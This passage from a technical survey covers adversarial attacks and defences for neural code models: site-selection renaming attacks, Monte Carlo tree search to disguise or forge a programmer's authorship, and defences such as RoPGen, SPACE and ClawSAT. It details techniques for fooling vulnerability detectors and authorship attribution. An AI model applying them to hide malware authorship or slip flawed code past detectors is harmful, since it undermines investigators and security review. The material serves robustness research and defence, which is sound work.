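$$x'_i = (1-z_i)\,x_i + z_i\,u_i$$

so $z_i=0$ keeps the old token and $z_i=1$ inserts the new one. When a variable occurs several times, all its positions switch together and count as one site. The attacker looks for the $z$ and $u$ that maximise the loss while editing at most $k$ sites. Here $k$ counts sites, whereas for the k-adversary it counts transformations.

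Gradient methods cannot work directly on a choice between 0 and 1, so Srikant and colleagues let each $z_i$ take any value from 0 to 1 and each $u_i$ spread a total weight of 1 over the vocabulary. The attack repeatedly moves $z$ and $u$ a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then projects the result back to the nearest values that satisfy the limits. Suppose three sites have weights 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 after a step, and the attacker may edit only one. The projection subtracts 0.35 from each weight and sets negative values to zero, which leaves 0.55, 0.45 and 0. At the end, the attack treats the fractional values as probabilities and samples an actual program from them.

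The choice of sites, $z$, and the choice of tokens, $u$, depend on each other, since the best site depends on what the attacker can write there. Srikant and colleagues compare joint optimisation, which updates $z$ and $u$ in the same step, with alternating optimisation, which improves the sites with the tokens fixed and then the tokens with the sites fixed. An alternating round takes about twice as much computation, but three rounds gave better results at five sites than ten rounds of joint optimisation.

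They also found that the loss changed abruptly as $z$ and $u$ moved, so the gradient at one point was a poor guide to the loss further away. They therefore used randomised smoothing, which averages the loss over ten copies of $u$, each with slight random noise added. In one example, choosing the site well did not change the model's prediction, `call`. With smoothing, the attack found the variable name `datetime`, which changed the prediction to `create`.

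### Results against the earlier attack

Srikant and colleagues tested seq2seq with six of the eight transformations. They dropped the other two, the try-catch block and the unrolled loop, which had a negligible effect on the model. The test sets held about 2,800 Python and 2,300 Java functions whose names the model had predicted perfectly. These functions were probably easier than average, because the same kind of model has an F1 of only about 34 on the full Python test set.

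The table gives attack success rates (ASR) in per cent. Srikant and colleagues score each predicted name word by word, so an attack that spoils one word of a two-word name counts as half a success. The figures are therefore not comparable with the 94% that Yefet and colleagues reported for renaming on code2vec.

| Attack | Python, 1 site | Python, 5 sites | Java, 1 site | Java, 5 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
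| Random sites, tokens chosen by gradient (Ramakrishnan and colleagues) | 19.9 | 37.5 | 22.9 | 33.2 |
| Joint optimisation | 23.3 | 42.0 | 23.3 | 33.7 |
| Alternating optimisation | 23.2 | 43.5 | 26.0 | 33.4 |
| Joint, with smoothing | 24.0 | 48.7 | 26.7 | 38.3 |
| Alternating, with smoothing | 30.3 | 51.7 | 29.1 | 40.5 |

The abstract reports a 52% improvement over the earlier attack, but this is the relative increase for Python with one site, the most favourable of the four comparisons. The other increases are 38%, 27% and 22%.

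Choosing the sites also contributed less than the paper's emphasis suggests. In Python, alternating optimisation without smoothing added 3 points with one site and 6 with five, and smoothing added another 7 and 8 respectively. In Java with five sites, choosing better sites added only a quarter of a point, while smoothing added 7. Smoothing adds noise to the token variables, so most of the gain probably came from a better search for words.

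Random edits changed none of the predictions, even at five random sites. Srikant and colleagues take this as evidence that an attacker needs a principled search. But a rate of exactly zero over thousands of functions is surprising, given that random names had fooled code2vec on 66% of methods. The attacker in the code2vec experiment had several tries per variable, but that explains at most part of the difference.

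When Srikant and colleagues removed print statements from the permitted edits, the strongest attack still succeeded 51.2% of the time with five sites, so its success does not depend on the one edit that changes a program's output. They also tested an earlier defence by training seq2seq with placeholders instead of variable and parameter names. Hiding the names in training and at test time had reduced the success of both attacks on code2vec to zero. For seq2seq, it reduced the attack success rate with one site but left it largely unchanged with five. The attacker could still write misleading words into strings, field names and dead code, which the placeholders did not cover.

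### Testing the hardened models

Srikant and colleagues then adversarially trained two versions of seq2seq, one against the attack by Ramakrishnan and colleagues and one against their own strongest attack. They ran three attacks on each model, allowing each attack to change one site. The table again gives the ASR in per cent.

| Training | Random sites | Alternating | Alternating, with smoothing |
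|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.9 | 23.2 | 30.3 |
| Against the random-site attack | 18.0 | 18.9 | 19.1 |
| Against alternating with smoothing | 12.7 | 13.0 | 13.8 |

The earlier defence reduced the stronger attack's success rate from 30.3% to 19.1%, while the random-site attack's rate fell by less than 2 points. This suggests that the defence had not merely adapted to the earlier attack. A possible explanation is that training draws new random sites on every pass and so eventually covers most sites, whereas an attacker at test time gets only one draw. Training against the stronger attack worked better still, which agrees with what *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* observes, that training against attacks which find higher losses typically produces better models. A later method, ClawSAT, combines adversarial training with a step that gives equivalent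 programs similar representations.

On each hardened model, the three attacks succeed at nearly the same rate. This may be because the models have few weaknesses left for a better search to find. It may also be because all three attacks use gradients to choose words, and training can make gradients uninformative without removing the errors they once helped attacks find. In that case, a search that used only the model's outputs might still find those errors.

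Srikant and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations in the one-site case by trying every possible edit. Even with 10,000 possible tokens and eight sites to choose from, a function has only 80,000 edited versions, which a model at the speed assumed above would process in 80 seconds. Doing this for a few hundred functions would have given the exact maximum for each and shown how much the gradient attacks had missed.

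Srikant and colleagues also did not test the hardened models against the attack with five sites, even though using five sites raised the ASR on the undefended model from 30.3% to 51.7%. They report no F1 for the hardened models on unedited code, so any loss of clean accuracy is unknown.

### A theory for discrete edits

In *Discrete Adversarial Attack to Models of Code*, Gao, Wang and Wang (2023) worked on both attack and defence. Their attack uses behaviour-preserving transformations and applies to a broad range of code models. They report that it is significantly more effective than earlier attacks on models with and without defences. If so, some of the protection that earlier papers measured depended on the attacks those papers used.

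They describe their main defensive contribution as a theoretical foundation for adversarial training against discrete edits. Code models needed one because the usual justification for adversarial training comes from images. When the attacker jumps from one program to another, it is not obvious that training on the worst program found so far will reduce the worst-case loss.

A standard fact about maxima covers the simplest case. Write the worst-case loss on a program as

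$$R(\theta) = \max_{x'\in T_k(x)} L(f_\theta(x'),\,y)$$

and suppose that $T_k(x)$ is finite and that one program $x^*$ has a higher loss than all the others. After a small enough change in the weights, $x^*$ will still have the highest loss, so near the current weights $R$ is the same function as the loss on $x^*$. It follows that

$$\nabla_\theta R(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x^*),\,y)$$

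An ordinary training step on $x^*$ therefore also lowers the worst-case loss. The argument requires smoothness only in the weights, so the edits can be discrete. But it also requires finding the true maximum, which no search can guarantee for realistic values of $k$.

Gao and colleagues derive a simple form of adversarial training from their theoretical results. They report that it made every model they evaluated more robust to both their own attack and earlier ones, by a wider margin than competing defences. But people who design an attack and a defence together tend to have the same weaknesses in mind for both, so an attack by another group would be a more informative test of the defence.

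### What an approximate maximum leaves open

Suppose the search during training returns a program $\tilde x$ instead of the true maximum $x^*$. Then

$$L(f_\theta(\tilde x),\,y) \;\le\; R(\theta)$$

and training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Pushing a lower bound down gives no guarantee about the quantity above it. Imagine a detector that assigns a probability of 0.6 to the correct label on the worst edited program the search has found, and 0.1 on another that it has missed. In terms of the usual loss, $-\log p$, these are 0.51 and 2.30. Training might raise the first probability to 0.95 and leave the second at 0.1. The recorded training loss on this program would fall from 0.51 to 0.05 while the worst-case loss stayed at 2.30. Training on one program often helps with similar ones, and the results for seq2seq suggest that it did there, but nothing in the objective ensures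 it.

The same inequality applies when researchers measure robustness. An attack that misses the worst program makes a model look more robust than it is. *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* (2022), which introduced the attack and measurement framework CARROT, therefore treats stronger attacks as giving closer approximations of a model's true robustness. If defenders use the same weak search for training and testing, both figures will be too favourable because the search misses the worst programs.

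A later attacker can search for adversarial programs that the training search missed, for example by trying pairs of words that have low scores individually, editing more sites than the defender allowed for, or replacing the gradient with a search that queries the model thousands of times. None of these methods needs a new kind of edit. An attacker who adds one produces programs outside $T_k(x)$, and even an exact maximum during training would not guarantee robustness to those. Later work on vulnerability detectors measured this problem directly.

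## Disguising and recognising the author of a program

Authorship attribution is the task of identifying which of a known group of programmers wrote a piece of code, using only its style. Investigators can use it to trace malware or settle a copyright dispute. A developer of anti-censorship tools may need to evade attribution to stay hidden, and a malware author may want to shift the blame to someone else. Unlike in finding a flaw or naming a function, even the choice between `for` and `while` is legitimate evidence in this task.

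### A tree search over coding habits

Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, attacked two methods of identifying a program's author. The first is neural and feeds the program's tokens to a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a kind of recurrent network. The second takes features from the tokens and the syntax tree and passes them to a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They used 1,632 C++ files from the 2017 Google Code Jam, in which 204 competitors had solved the same eight problems. They trained the models on seven problems and tested them on the eighth. The LSTM identified the right author for 88.4% of files and the random forest for 90.4%.

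The attack is black-box, and the attacker sees a score for every author. The attacker can change these scores using 36 style transformations, which replace one coding habit with another. The last column shows how much each family of transformations contributed to successful imitations against the LSTM.

| Family | Transformations | Example | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | 14 | Replace a C++ `string` with a `char` array | 17.9% |
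| Library calls | 9 | Print with `printf` instead of `cout` | 19.6% |
| Control flow | 5 | Move a block of code into a new function | 9.7% |
| Templates | 4 | Rename variables to names the target author uses | 48.0% |
| Miscellaneous | 4 | Add or remove optional braces | 4.8% |

Quiring and colleagues left out indentation and other layout because a formatting tool erases it. A classifier that used layout alone recognised 27.5% of the programmers before formatting and 4.5% afterwards.

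A single edit often leaves the scores unchanged, so an attacker who only ever looks one edit ahead can get stuck. Monte Carlo tree search, best known from the Go program AlphaGo, looks further. Each node in the tree is a version of the program and each edge is a transformation. The attack repeats four steps:

1. **Selection.** It walks down the tree to a version it has not yet explored. To choose the branch, it alternates between the highest average score, the fewest visits and the widest spread of scores.
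2. **Simulation.** From that version it tries random sequences of up to five transformations and has the classifier score each result.
3. **Expansion.** It adds the new versions to the tree.
4. **Backpropagation.** It records each score at every node on the way back to the root.

After a set number of rounds, the attack keeps the first edit on the branch with the best average score. It then builds a new tree from the edited program and continues until the classifier gives the desired answer or the scores stop improving. In one case, four changes were enough to make the classifier attribute one competitor's program to another: a new name for the type `double`, a `while` loop in place of a `for` loop, a declaration moved out of the loop header, and `printf` in place of `cout`.

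To check that the edits preserved behaviour, Quiring and colleagues ran the edited programs on the competition's test input for each problem, and the output never changed. This is good evidence that the programs are equivalent but not proof, as they acknowledge. For instance, the `char` array that replaces a `string` has a fixed size, so a long enough input would break the edited program but not the original. They also asked 15 students and professionals to tell original files from modified ones. The participants were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

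The attack hid the author in 99% of cases against both methods, usually by adding, changing or removing fewer than five lines in files that averaged 74 lines. To test imitation, Quiring and colleagues tried to pass off code by each of 20 programmers as the work of each of the others. When the attack could copy names and types from two files by the target author, it succeeded 81.3% of the time against the LSTM and 77.3% against the random forest. Without those files, the rates were 69.1% and 71.2%.

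Quiring and colleagues also tried a transfer attack. They trained a substitute for the random forest on different files by the same authors and attacked that instead. Of the programs that fooled the substitute, 79% also fooled the original, for an overall success rate of 52%. Yefet and colleagues, by contrast, had found no significant transfer between their models of code. A plausible reason is that a name like `ttypes` exploits a quirk of one network, whereas rewriting a program in Bob's style changes evidence that any attribution model would use.

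### Training on imitations

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *RoPGen*, set out to harden two neural methods: DL-CAIS, the LSTM-based method that Quiring and colleagues had attacked, and PbNN, which builds on code2vec. They first designed two faster attacks based on 23 style attributes, such as naming convention, loop form and memory allocation. The imitation attack works out the target author's usual value for each attribute from samples of their code, then edits the attacker's program wherever it differs. The hiding attack does the same but also selects the target, favouring authors whose style would require changing many lines. Neither attack queries the model. An imitation takes 1.5 seconds on average, compared with about 40 minutes for the tree search.

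The defence uses the imitation attack to produce training data. It rewrites a programmer's files in the styles of the other authors and keeps the true author as the label. To recognise Alice's code in Bob's style, a network has to use the traces of Alice that the rewriting left unchanged. The defence also makes a second set of programs, with smaller changes, by taking each sequence of edits that fooled the undefended model and applying it to every training program.

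The two sets enter the training in different ways. The full network trains on the imitations, while several sub-networks train on the programs with smaller changes. Each sub-network consists of the first part of every layer, and it shares its weights with the full network. If $(u,v)$ is an imitation with its true author and $(u',v')$ a program with smaller changes and its author, the loss is

$$L\big(f_\theta(u),\,v\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{n} L\big(f_{\theta_j}(u'),\,v'\big)$$

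where $\theta_j$ stands for the weights that belong to sub-network $j$. The sum adds a second gradient to the ordinary one at every update, which Li and colleagues call gradient augmentation. For DL-CAIS on the Code Jam files, they used three sub-networks, each at least 80% as wide as the full network. The shared weights must therefore identify the author even when up to a fifth of each layer is missing.

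The abstract of *RoPGen* reports that success rates fell by 22.8% for targeted attacks and 41.0% for untargeted ones. These are percentage points, as the average targeted rate fell from about 28% to 6% and the untargeted rate from about 65% to 24%. Two-thirds of the measurements behind these averages come from the new imitation and hiding attacks, so the averages hide a large difference between those attacks and the tree search. The next table averages over the four models that faced both kinds of attack, with the tree search limited to three edits per program. The targeted rates count all test programs, including those the model misattributed before any attack.

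| Attack | Original models | With RoPGen |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation (targeted) | 30.9% | 4.6% |
| Tree search, targeted | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| Hiding (untargeted) | 76.9% | 18.5% |
| Tree search, untargeted | 59.6% | 37.7% |

RoPGen works best against the attacks that supplied its training data. Against the tree-search attack, it reduced successful targeted attacks by about half and successful untargeted attacks by little more than a third.

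The imitation and hiding attacks do not depend on the model, so the original and hardened networks were in effect tested on the same adversarial examples. Li and colleagues do not say whether they reran the tree search on the hardened networks. There is weak evidence that they did, because three partly hardened versions of DL-CAIS had higher targeted attack success rates than the original, up to 27.0% against 22.2%. Examples found on the original should have worked best against the original. If they did not rerun the search, the hardened networks' tree-search success rates in the table are probably too low.

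The limit of three edits matters more. Quiring and colleagues let the search keep adding edits, and imitated other authors 81.3% of the time against the LSTM. With three edits, the rate for DL-CAIS on files from the same competition was 22.2%. Li and colleagues tried other limits on this model:

| Edits allowed | Targeted, original | Targeted, RoPGen | Untargeted, original | Untargeted, RoPGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
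| 1 | 5.8% | 5.7% | 45.2% | 28.3% |
| 3 | 22.2% | 19.4% | 87.7% | 58.3% |
| 5 | 38.8% | 37.7% | 90.5% | 66.6% |

At five edits, almost no protection remains against a targeted tree search. The untargeted attack is still clearly harder than before, but it succeeds two times in three.

Most of the benefit on these files came from the extra data. Without gradient augmentation, the hiding attack succeeded 15.4% of the time instead of 15.0%, and the untargeted tree search 62.7% instead of 58.3%. The choice of data mattered far more. When Li and colleagues trained DL-CAIS on tree-search examples alone, the success rate of the untargeted tree search fell to 61.4%, but that of the hiding attack rose from 94.8% to 100%, even though the two attacks used similar edits.

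Training with RoPGen made DL-CAIS slightly more accurate on unedited code, but it lowered PbNN's accuracy by 6.5 points on average, and from 84.8% to 67.6% on the Code Jam files. It also increased PbNN's training time on those files from about one minute to 98. Other researchers have since used RoPGen as a baseline in defect and clone detection too.

### Later attribution models

Later papers provide only indirect evidence about RoPGen's gains. *Enhancing Robustness of Code Authorship Attribution through Expert Feature Knowledge* (Guo, Fu and Chen, 2024) reports average attack success rates against its method of 14.3% for targeted attacks and 20.8% for untargeted ones, compared with 37.8% and 46.7% for mainstream attribution methods. These averages give no separate figure for RoPGen, but they suggest that, two years after RoPGen, a defence its designers considered a significant improvement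 still let through about one in five untargeted attacks.

Larger pre-trained models can also make authorship attribution more robust. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, fine-tuned seven of them, including CodeBERT and Code Llama, and compared them with PbNN. Attacks succeeded on PbNN 42.18% of the time and less often on every pre-trained model except Code Llama, which was only partly fine-tuned. Size did not explain the differences. The smaller pre-trained models relied on many kinds of token, while PbNN relied heavily on comments and preprocessor lines, and Code Llama on keywords. Changing only a few kinds of token does less damage to a model that also relies on others.

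Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, used general-purpose language models without training them for the task. Given one sample of code per author, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the right author out of 500 about 65% of the time. To stay within the input limit, the models compared up to 12 authors at a time, and the winners went on to the next round. Choi and colleagues describe the models' resistance to misattribution attacks as promising, and found that prompts that account for such attacks improved it. But the models answered with a name and an explanation, not the score for every author that a tree search needs, so the attacker lacks the feedback that made the original attack effective.

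### Habits that are informative and hard to forge

Complete robustness to behaviour-preserving changes would make attribution impossible, because correct solutions to the same Code Jam problem all do the same thing. A model that ignored every such change would have to name the same author for all 204 solutions. An attribution model must therefore rely on differences that leave behaviour unchanged but that an attacker cannot easily produce.

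A habit that is easy to copy stops being evidence once forgery is a possibility. Suppose Bob uses `while` loops in 90% of his programs and other programmers use them in 20%. If nobody is cheating, finding a `while` loop favours Bob by a factor of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. But a forger who knows Bob's habit will use `while` every time. The relevant comparison is then

$$\frac{P(\texttt{while}\mid\text{Bob wrote it})}{P(\texttt{while}\mid\text{a forger is imitating Bob})}=\frac{0.9}{1}=0.9$$

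and the loop says nothing in favour of Bob. A habit keeps its value only to the extent that forgers fail to reproduce it.

Forgers seem to leave traces. In *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code*, Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues (2022) tried to conceal authors by normalising code, imitating other styles and obfuscating, and concluded that anonymisation is "a hard and open problem". This is compatible with the 99% success of the tree search, which only had to fool one fixed classifier. An investigator can train another classifier on the remaining traces, much as RoPGen does.

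Quiring and colleagues suggest looking for patterns that are complex or closely tied to what the program does. But the closer the tie, the less freedom the programmer had, and the less the pattern reveals about them. Dipongkor and colleagues saw this in solutions to LeetCode programming exercises, where tight constraints led different programmers to use the same idioms and the models mistook one programmer for another. The most useful patterns probably come from choices that have several workable options and are laborious to change, such as the algorithm or how the program is divided into functions.

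How much work it takes to disguise or imitate a programmer's style depends on the attacker's tools. In *Recognizing and Imitating Programmer Style*, Simko, Zettlemoyer and Kohno (2018) studied programmers who forged each other's style by hand, and proposed features that might resist such forgeries. A year later, Quiring and colleagues reported a higher success rate with automatic forgeries. Li and colleagues limited their 23 attributes to those a tool could change automatically, on the grounds that attackers would not exploit the others. A hardened network may well have learned to rely on the excluded attributes, and a language model that can rewrite a whole program could make some of them easy to change.

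## Regularising code models so that equivalent programs get similar representations

Training on RoPGen's edited programs was slow and protected best against the attacks that had produced them. Other defenders worked on the vectors inside the network instead of generating edited programs. If `range` and a renamed copy of it get nearly the same vector, the later layers will usually give both the same answer, without a prior search for the most harmful name. This approach could save computation and work without a list of edits. But *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that regularisation can protect less against targeted attacks than adversarial training, though it usually takes less computation.

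### SPACE: shifting the embeddings of identifiers

Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, introduced a method called Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Embeddings (SPACE). It keeps the min-max objective of adversarial training but replaces the edited program with a shifted embedding. CodeBERT splits a program into $n$ sub-words (`string_a` becomes `string`, `_` and `a`) and looks up a vector for each, which gives a matrix $\phi(x)$ with $n$ rows. SPACE then solves

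$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_F\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(\phi(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $\delta$ is a matrix of shifts, one row per sub-word, and $\lVert\delta\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The loss changes smoothly with $\delta$, so a gradient shows which way to move.

Earlier work on ordinary text shifted every row independently. Li, Wu and Zhao argue that this does not suit code, because a small shift to a keyword might correspond to a different program, and shifting two occurrences of one variable differently would in effect split it into two variables. SPACE therefore leaves keywords unchanged. It gives each identifier $i$ a single block of shifts $\delta^i$, limits the size of that block to $\epsilon$, and applies it to every occurrence of the name.

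For each batch, training proceeds as follows:

1. Set every $\delta^i$ to zero.
2. Run the network and compute the gradient of the loss, both for the weights and for each $\delta^i$. Add the weight gradient to a running average.
3. Move each $\delta^i$ a distance $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss. If its size now exceeds $\epsilon$, shrink it back to $\epsilon$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network has run $K$ times, then update the weights with the average.

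The experiments used $K=3$. The first of the three runs uses the unedited program, which probably helps to preserve clean accuracy. Training takes roughly three times the usual compute because each batch needs three runs. This is far less compute than an attack that queries the model thousands of times, but no less than the single-step renaming that Yefet and colleagues used to harden code2vec.

### Accuracy and attack success with SPACE

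The main test was vulnerability detection. Li, Wu and Zhao call their dataset Defects4J, but they cite and describe Devign, and their CodeBERT baseline of 62.08% matches the published Devign score. SPACE raised CodeBERT's score to 66.01%. The table shows results for GraphCodeBERT, a related model that also takes the data flow between variables as input. The last column is calculated from the accuracy and the ALERT figure.

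| Training | Clean accuracy | ASR, MHM | ASR, ALERT | Robust accuracy, ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.1% | 55.2% | 77.0% | 14.8% |
| Transformed copies added | 63.5% | 56.2% | 75.9% | 15.3% |
| Worst-case shifts, all tokens | 64.5% | 52.4% | 73.5% | 17.1% |
| Random shifts, identifiers only | 65.1% | 50.3% | 69.5% | 19.8% |
| SPACE | 66.1% | 44.3% | 65.9% | 22.6% |

MHM and ALERT are renaming attacks that need only the model's output probabilities. They are a good choice here because a defence that merely made gradients uninformative would not stop them. SPACE lowers the success rates of both attacks by about 11 points without losing clean accuracy, which few earlier defences managed. ALERT still makes the hardened model mislabel two-thirds of the functions it had labelled correctly.

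Random shifts account for 7.4 of the 11.1 points gained against ALERT, and 4.9 of the 10.9 against MHM. Finding the worst direction therefore matters less than the min-max formula implies. All these figures come from single training runs. With about 2,700 test functions, each accuracy has a sampling error of nearly a point, so the two-point accuracy gain for GraphCodeBERT is less certain than the drop in attack success.

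For code search, Li, Wu and Zhao used a fixed test set built with three of the transformations from Ramakrishnan and colleagues. On the edited code, GraphCodeBERT's mean reciprocal rank (out of 100) fell from 71.3 to 64.7 without SPACE, but only from 72.4 to 70.3 with it. The edits were not chosen for their effect on either model, so this test is milder than ALERT. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) later used SPACE as a baseline and found that it cut the average attack success rate in defect detection from 42.4% to 27.3%.

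### What a bounded shift can stand for

SPACE is based on the assumption that training a model to withstand small shifts in embedding space helps it handle real edits to code. The shifts in the Devign experiment were very small. Li, Wu and Zhao give a step size of 0.0005 but no value for $\epsilon$. In their printed algorithm, the network never trains on the third shift, so the largest shift used in training comes from two steps and measures at most 0.001 per identifier.

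For comparison, CodeBERT's embeddings have 768 coordinates, and models of this family usually initialise them randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02. Two unrelated vectors initialised this way are about $0.02\sqrt{2\cdot 768}\approx 0.8$ apart. Trained embeddings will differ somewhat, but the nearest real name is probably hundreds of times farther away than any shift applied in training. The shifted inputs therefore almost certainly don't match any possible program.

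They can still help indirectly. For a small radius $r$ and a single identifier with embedding $e$,

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le r} L(e+\delta)\;\approx\; L(e)+r\,\lVert\nabla_e L\rVert$$

so SPACE acts much like a penalty on the size of the gradient, a regulariser that *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* also lists. The first-order effect of replacing $e$ with another name's embedding $E_j$ is at most $\lVert E_j-e\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_e L\rVert$. A smaller gradient lowers this limit for every name, however distant. The argument works only if the loss changes in a nearly straight line between the two names, and over such distances it often does not. DAMP had to check each of its candidate names for the same reason.

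Many real edits cannot be expressed as a $\delta$ of any size. Adding an `if (0)` block adds rows to the matrix and shifts all later tokens. Rewriting a `for` loop as a `while` loop replaces a keyword, which SPACE holds fixed. Even a renaming has no corresponding $\delta$ if the new name splits into more sub-words than the old one, as it would if `upperhexdigits` replaced `low`. SPACE needs no list of edits to train, but because it perturbs only identifiers, it in effect covers only one kind of edit, renaming.

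Regularising only against identifier renaming may be the wrong defence for newer models. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, asked language models to predict what programs would output. Renaming variables slightly raised the accuracy of all five models in one comparison. Converting loops cut Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy from 59.6% to 29.0%, and unrolling them cut it to 16.1%. Names chosen by an attack might have lowered accuracy more than these renamings did, but a defence limited to identifiers would not address the loop failures.

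### Contrastive learning with one positive and one negative pair

Contrastive learning trains a network by comparing programs with each other. Take the function `range`, a copy with its variables renamed, and an unrelated function that opens a file. `range` and its copy form a positive pair, whose vectors should be similar. `range` and the file function form a negative pair, whose vectors should differ. Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the cosine similarities of the two pairs, which equal 1 when the vectors point the same way. The loss is

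$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{s^+/t}}{e^{s^+/t}+e^{s^-/t}}=\log\!\big(1+e^{(s^- - s^+)/t}\big)$$

where the temperature $t$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to the gap between the similarities. With $t=0.1$, similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.31, and similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.001. A network that returned the same vector for every program would have $s^+=s^-$ and a loss of 0.69, so the negative pair discourages the collapse that a plain distance penalty allows. In practice, the other programs in the batch serve as negatives.

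This loss trains the network to place equivalent programs closer to each other than to the negatives, but their vectors need not be equal. The negatives are unrelated functions, which are easy to tell apart, so they do not teach the network to separate a flawed function from its patched version, which may differ by a single `<`. A vulnerability detector would have to learn that distinction from its labelled data.

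### ClawSAT: adversarial views and staggered training

Jia, Srikant and colleagues (2022), in *CLAWSAT*, used attacks to choose the positive pairs. For each program $P$, their pre-training makes one copy with a random edit, $P_{\text{rand}}$, and one adversarial copy:

$$P_{\text{adv}}=\arg\max_{P'}\;\ell(P,P')$$

$P_{\text{adv}}$ is the edited program whose vector agrees least with the original's, and finding it requires no labels. Jia and colleagues approximate the maximum with the random-site attack by Ramakrishnan and colleagues. Training then minimises $\ell(P,P_{\text{rand}})+\ell(P_{\text{rand}},P_{\text{adv}})$. Unlike SPACE's shifts, the adversarial copies are real programs, but the method again needs a list of edits. Jia and colleagues use the same six as Srikant and colleagues.

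Fine-tuning tended to erase the benefit of adversarial pre-training. Jia and colleagues compared their pre-training with ContraCode, an earlier contrastive method that uses only random edits. On Python code summarisation, adversarial copies raised the F1 under attack from 15.5 to 19.1 when the pre-trained layers were frozen, but only from 29.0 to 30.0 when ordinary fine-tuning could change all the weights.

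They addressed this with staggered adversarial training. In each epoch, they first trained the model on all the unedited programs, then attacked the current model and trained it on the resulting adversarial programs. Standard adversarial training instead generates new attacks at every batch. The table gives F1 scores for the Python task, averaged over five runs.

| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Unedited code | Under attack |
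|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary | 33.3 | 26.2 |
| None, adversarial | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| ContraCode, ordinary | 36.3 | 29.0 |
| ContraCode, staggered | 41.0 | 39.8 |
| Adversarial copies, standard adversarial | 33.0 | 32.7 |
| ClawSAT (adversarial copies, staggered) | 42.1 | 40.7 |

ClawSAT beats ContraCode by 11.7 points under attack, but adding the staggered schedule to ContraCode already gains 10.8 of those points. The adversarial copies add less than a point, so most of the improvement in robustness comes from adversarial fine-tuning and little from reshaping the representation beforehand. Some of the improvement may come from extra training, since the printed algorithm passes through the data twice per staggered epoch. ClawSAT's advantage over ContraCode was only 2.7 points when a transformer replaced the recurrent network and 0.4 points for Java clone detection.

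A more direct check of the representations compared the closest training program to each of 100 test programs before and after an adversarial edit. The closest program stayed the same for 68% of the test programs with adversarial pre-training and 57% with ContraCode.

All the attacks on ClawSAT were white-box and used the same kinds of edit as its training. Most changed one randomly chosen site. With five sites, ClawSAT's F1 fell to 38.1 and ContraCode's to 25.1. Several of ClawSAT's designers had already published the stronger attack that chooses its sites and smooths the loss, but they tested ClawSAT with the older search by Ramakrishnan and colleagues. Their results also hint that protection transfers poorly between edits. Models fine-tuned only on inserted code scored about 35 under attack, against 40 to 41 when fine-tuning included renaming. The edits used in pre-training made little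 difference.

A defence can also train without comparing a program with its variants. Bui and Yu (2021), in *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code*, computed an "energy" from the network's raw scores $f_i(x)$ for each possible answer:

$$E(x)=-T\log\sum_i e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

Here $T$ is a temperature, and the energy is low when some answer has a high score. Their training rewards low energy on the task's own programs and high energy on unlabelled programs from another collection. They then applied five edits, including rewritten loops and `switch` statements, none of which were used in training. Averaged over five networks, the share of changed predictions fell from about 23% to 17%. This supports the idea that training can protect a model without a list of edits, but only against edits applied without a search. The measure also does not record whether the unchanged predictions were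 correct.

### Larger models

Embedding-space training has spread among general-purpose language models because finding real-token attacks during training takes so much computation. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this reasoning and a later method, MixAT, that puts some real-token attacks back. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves that, for a simplified model, training with a larger embedding radius lowers an upper bound on the loss under attacks on the input itself. This result gives some support to SPACE's central assumption, but the theory does not model program syntax and favours larger shifts than SPACE appears to have used.

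The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that training on transformed code is still the main defence for large code models. Some researchers now add a consistency term to the loss. In *Improving Code Understanding in Large Language Models through Concept-Aware Consistency Learning*, Ren, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters to complete edited programs. Their loss gives extra weight to the tokens that an edit affects and encourages the model to attend to them, but it does not compare representations. They measured how often a model's success or failure on a problem stayed the same across all edited versions, excluding problems it always failed. The average rose from 31.6% to 49.5%, compared with 42.9% for CodeFort, an earlier method that combines edits with consistency objectives. They used the same five kinds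 of edit for training and testing, and did not use an attack to search for the version most likely to make a model fail.

Work that acts directly on representations has mostly used small models. In *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) continued the pre-training of four 125-million-parameter models with a contrastive loss and six kinds of edit. They then tested the models on programs with all six edits applied where possible. On Java clone detection, GraphCodeBERT's score fell from 82.2 to 53.5, while the version trained with their method fell from 84.4 to 62.3. Across all their tests, the method recovered a median of 30% of the drop in score on clone detection and 9% on classification. For CodeBERT on clone detection, training on edited code without the contrastive loss produced a little over half of the average gain. He, Xu and colleagues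 claim robustness only to the family of edits they trained on.

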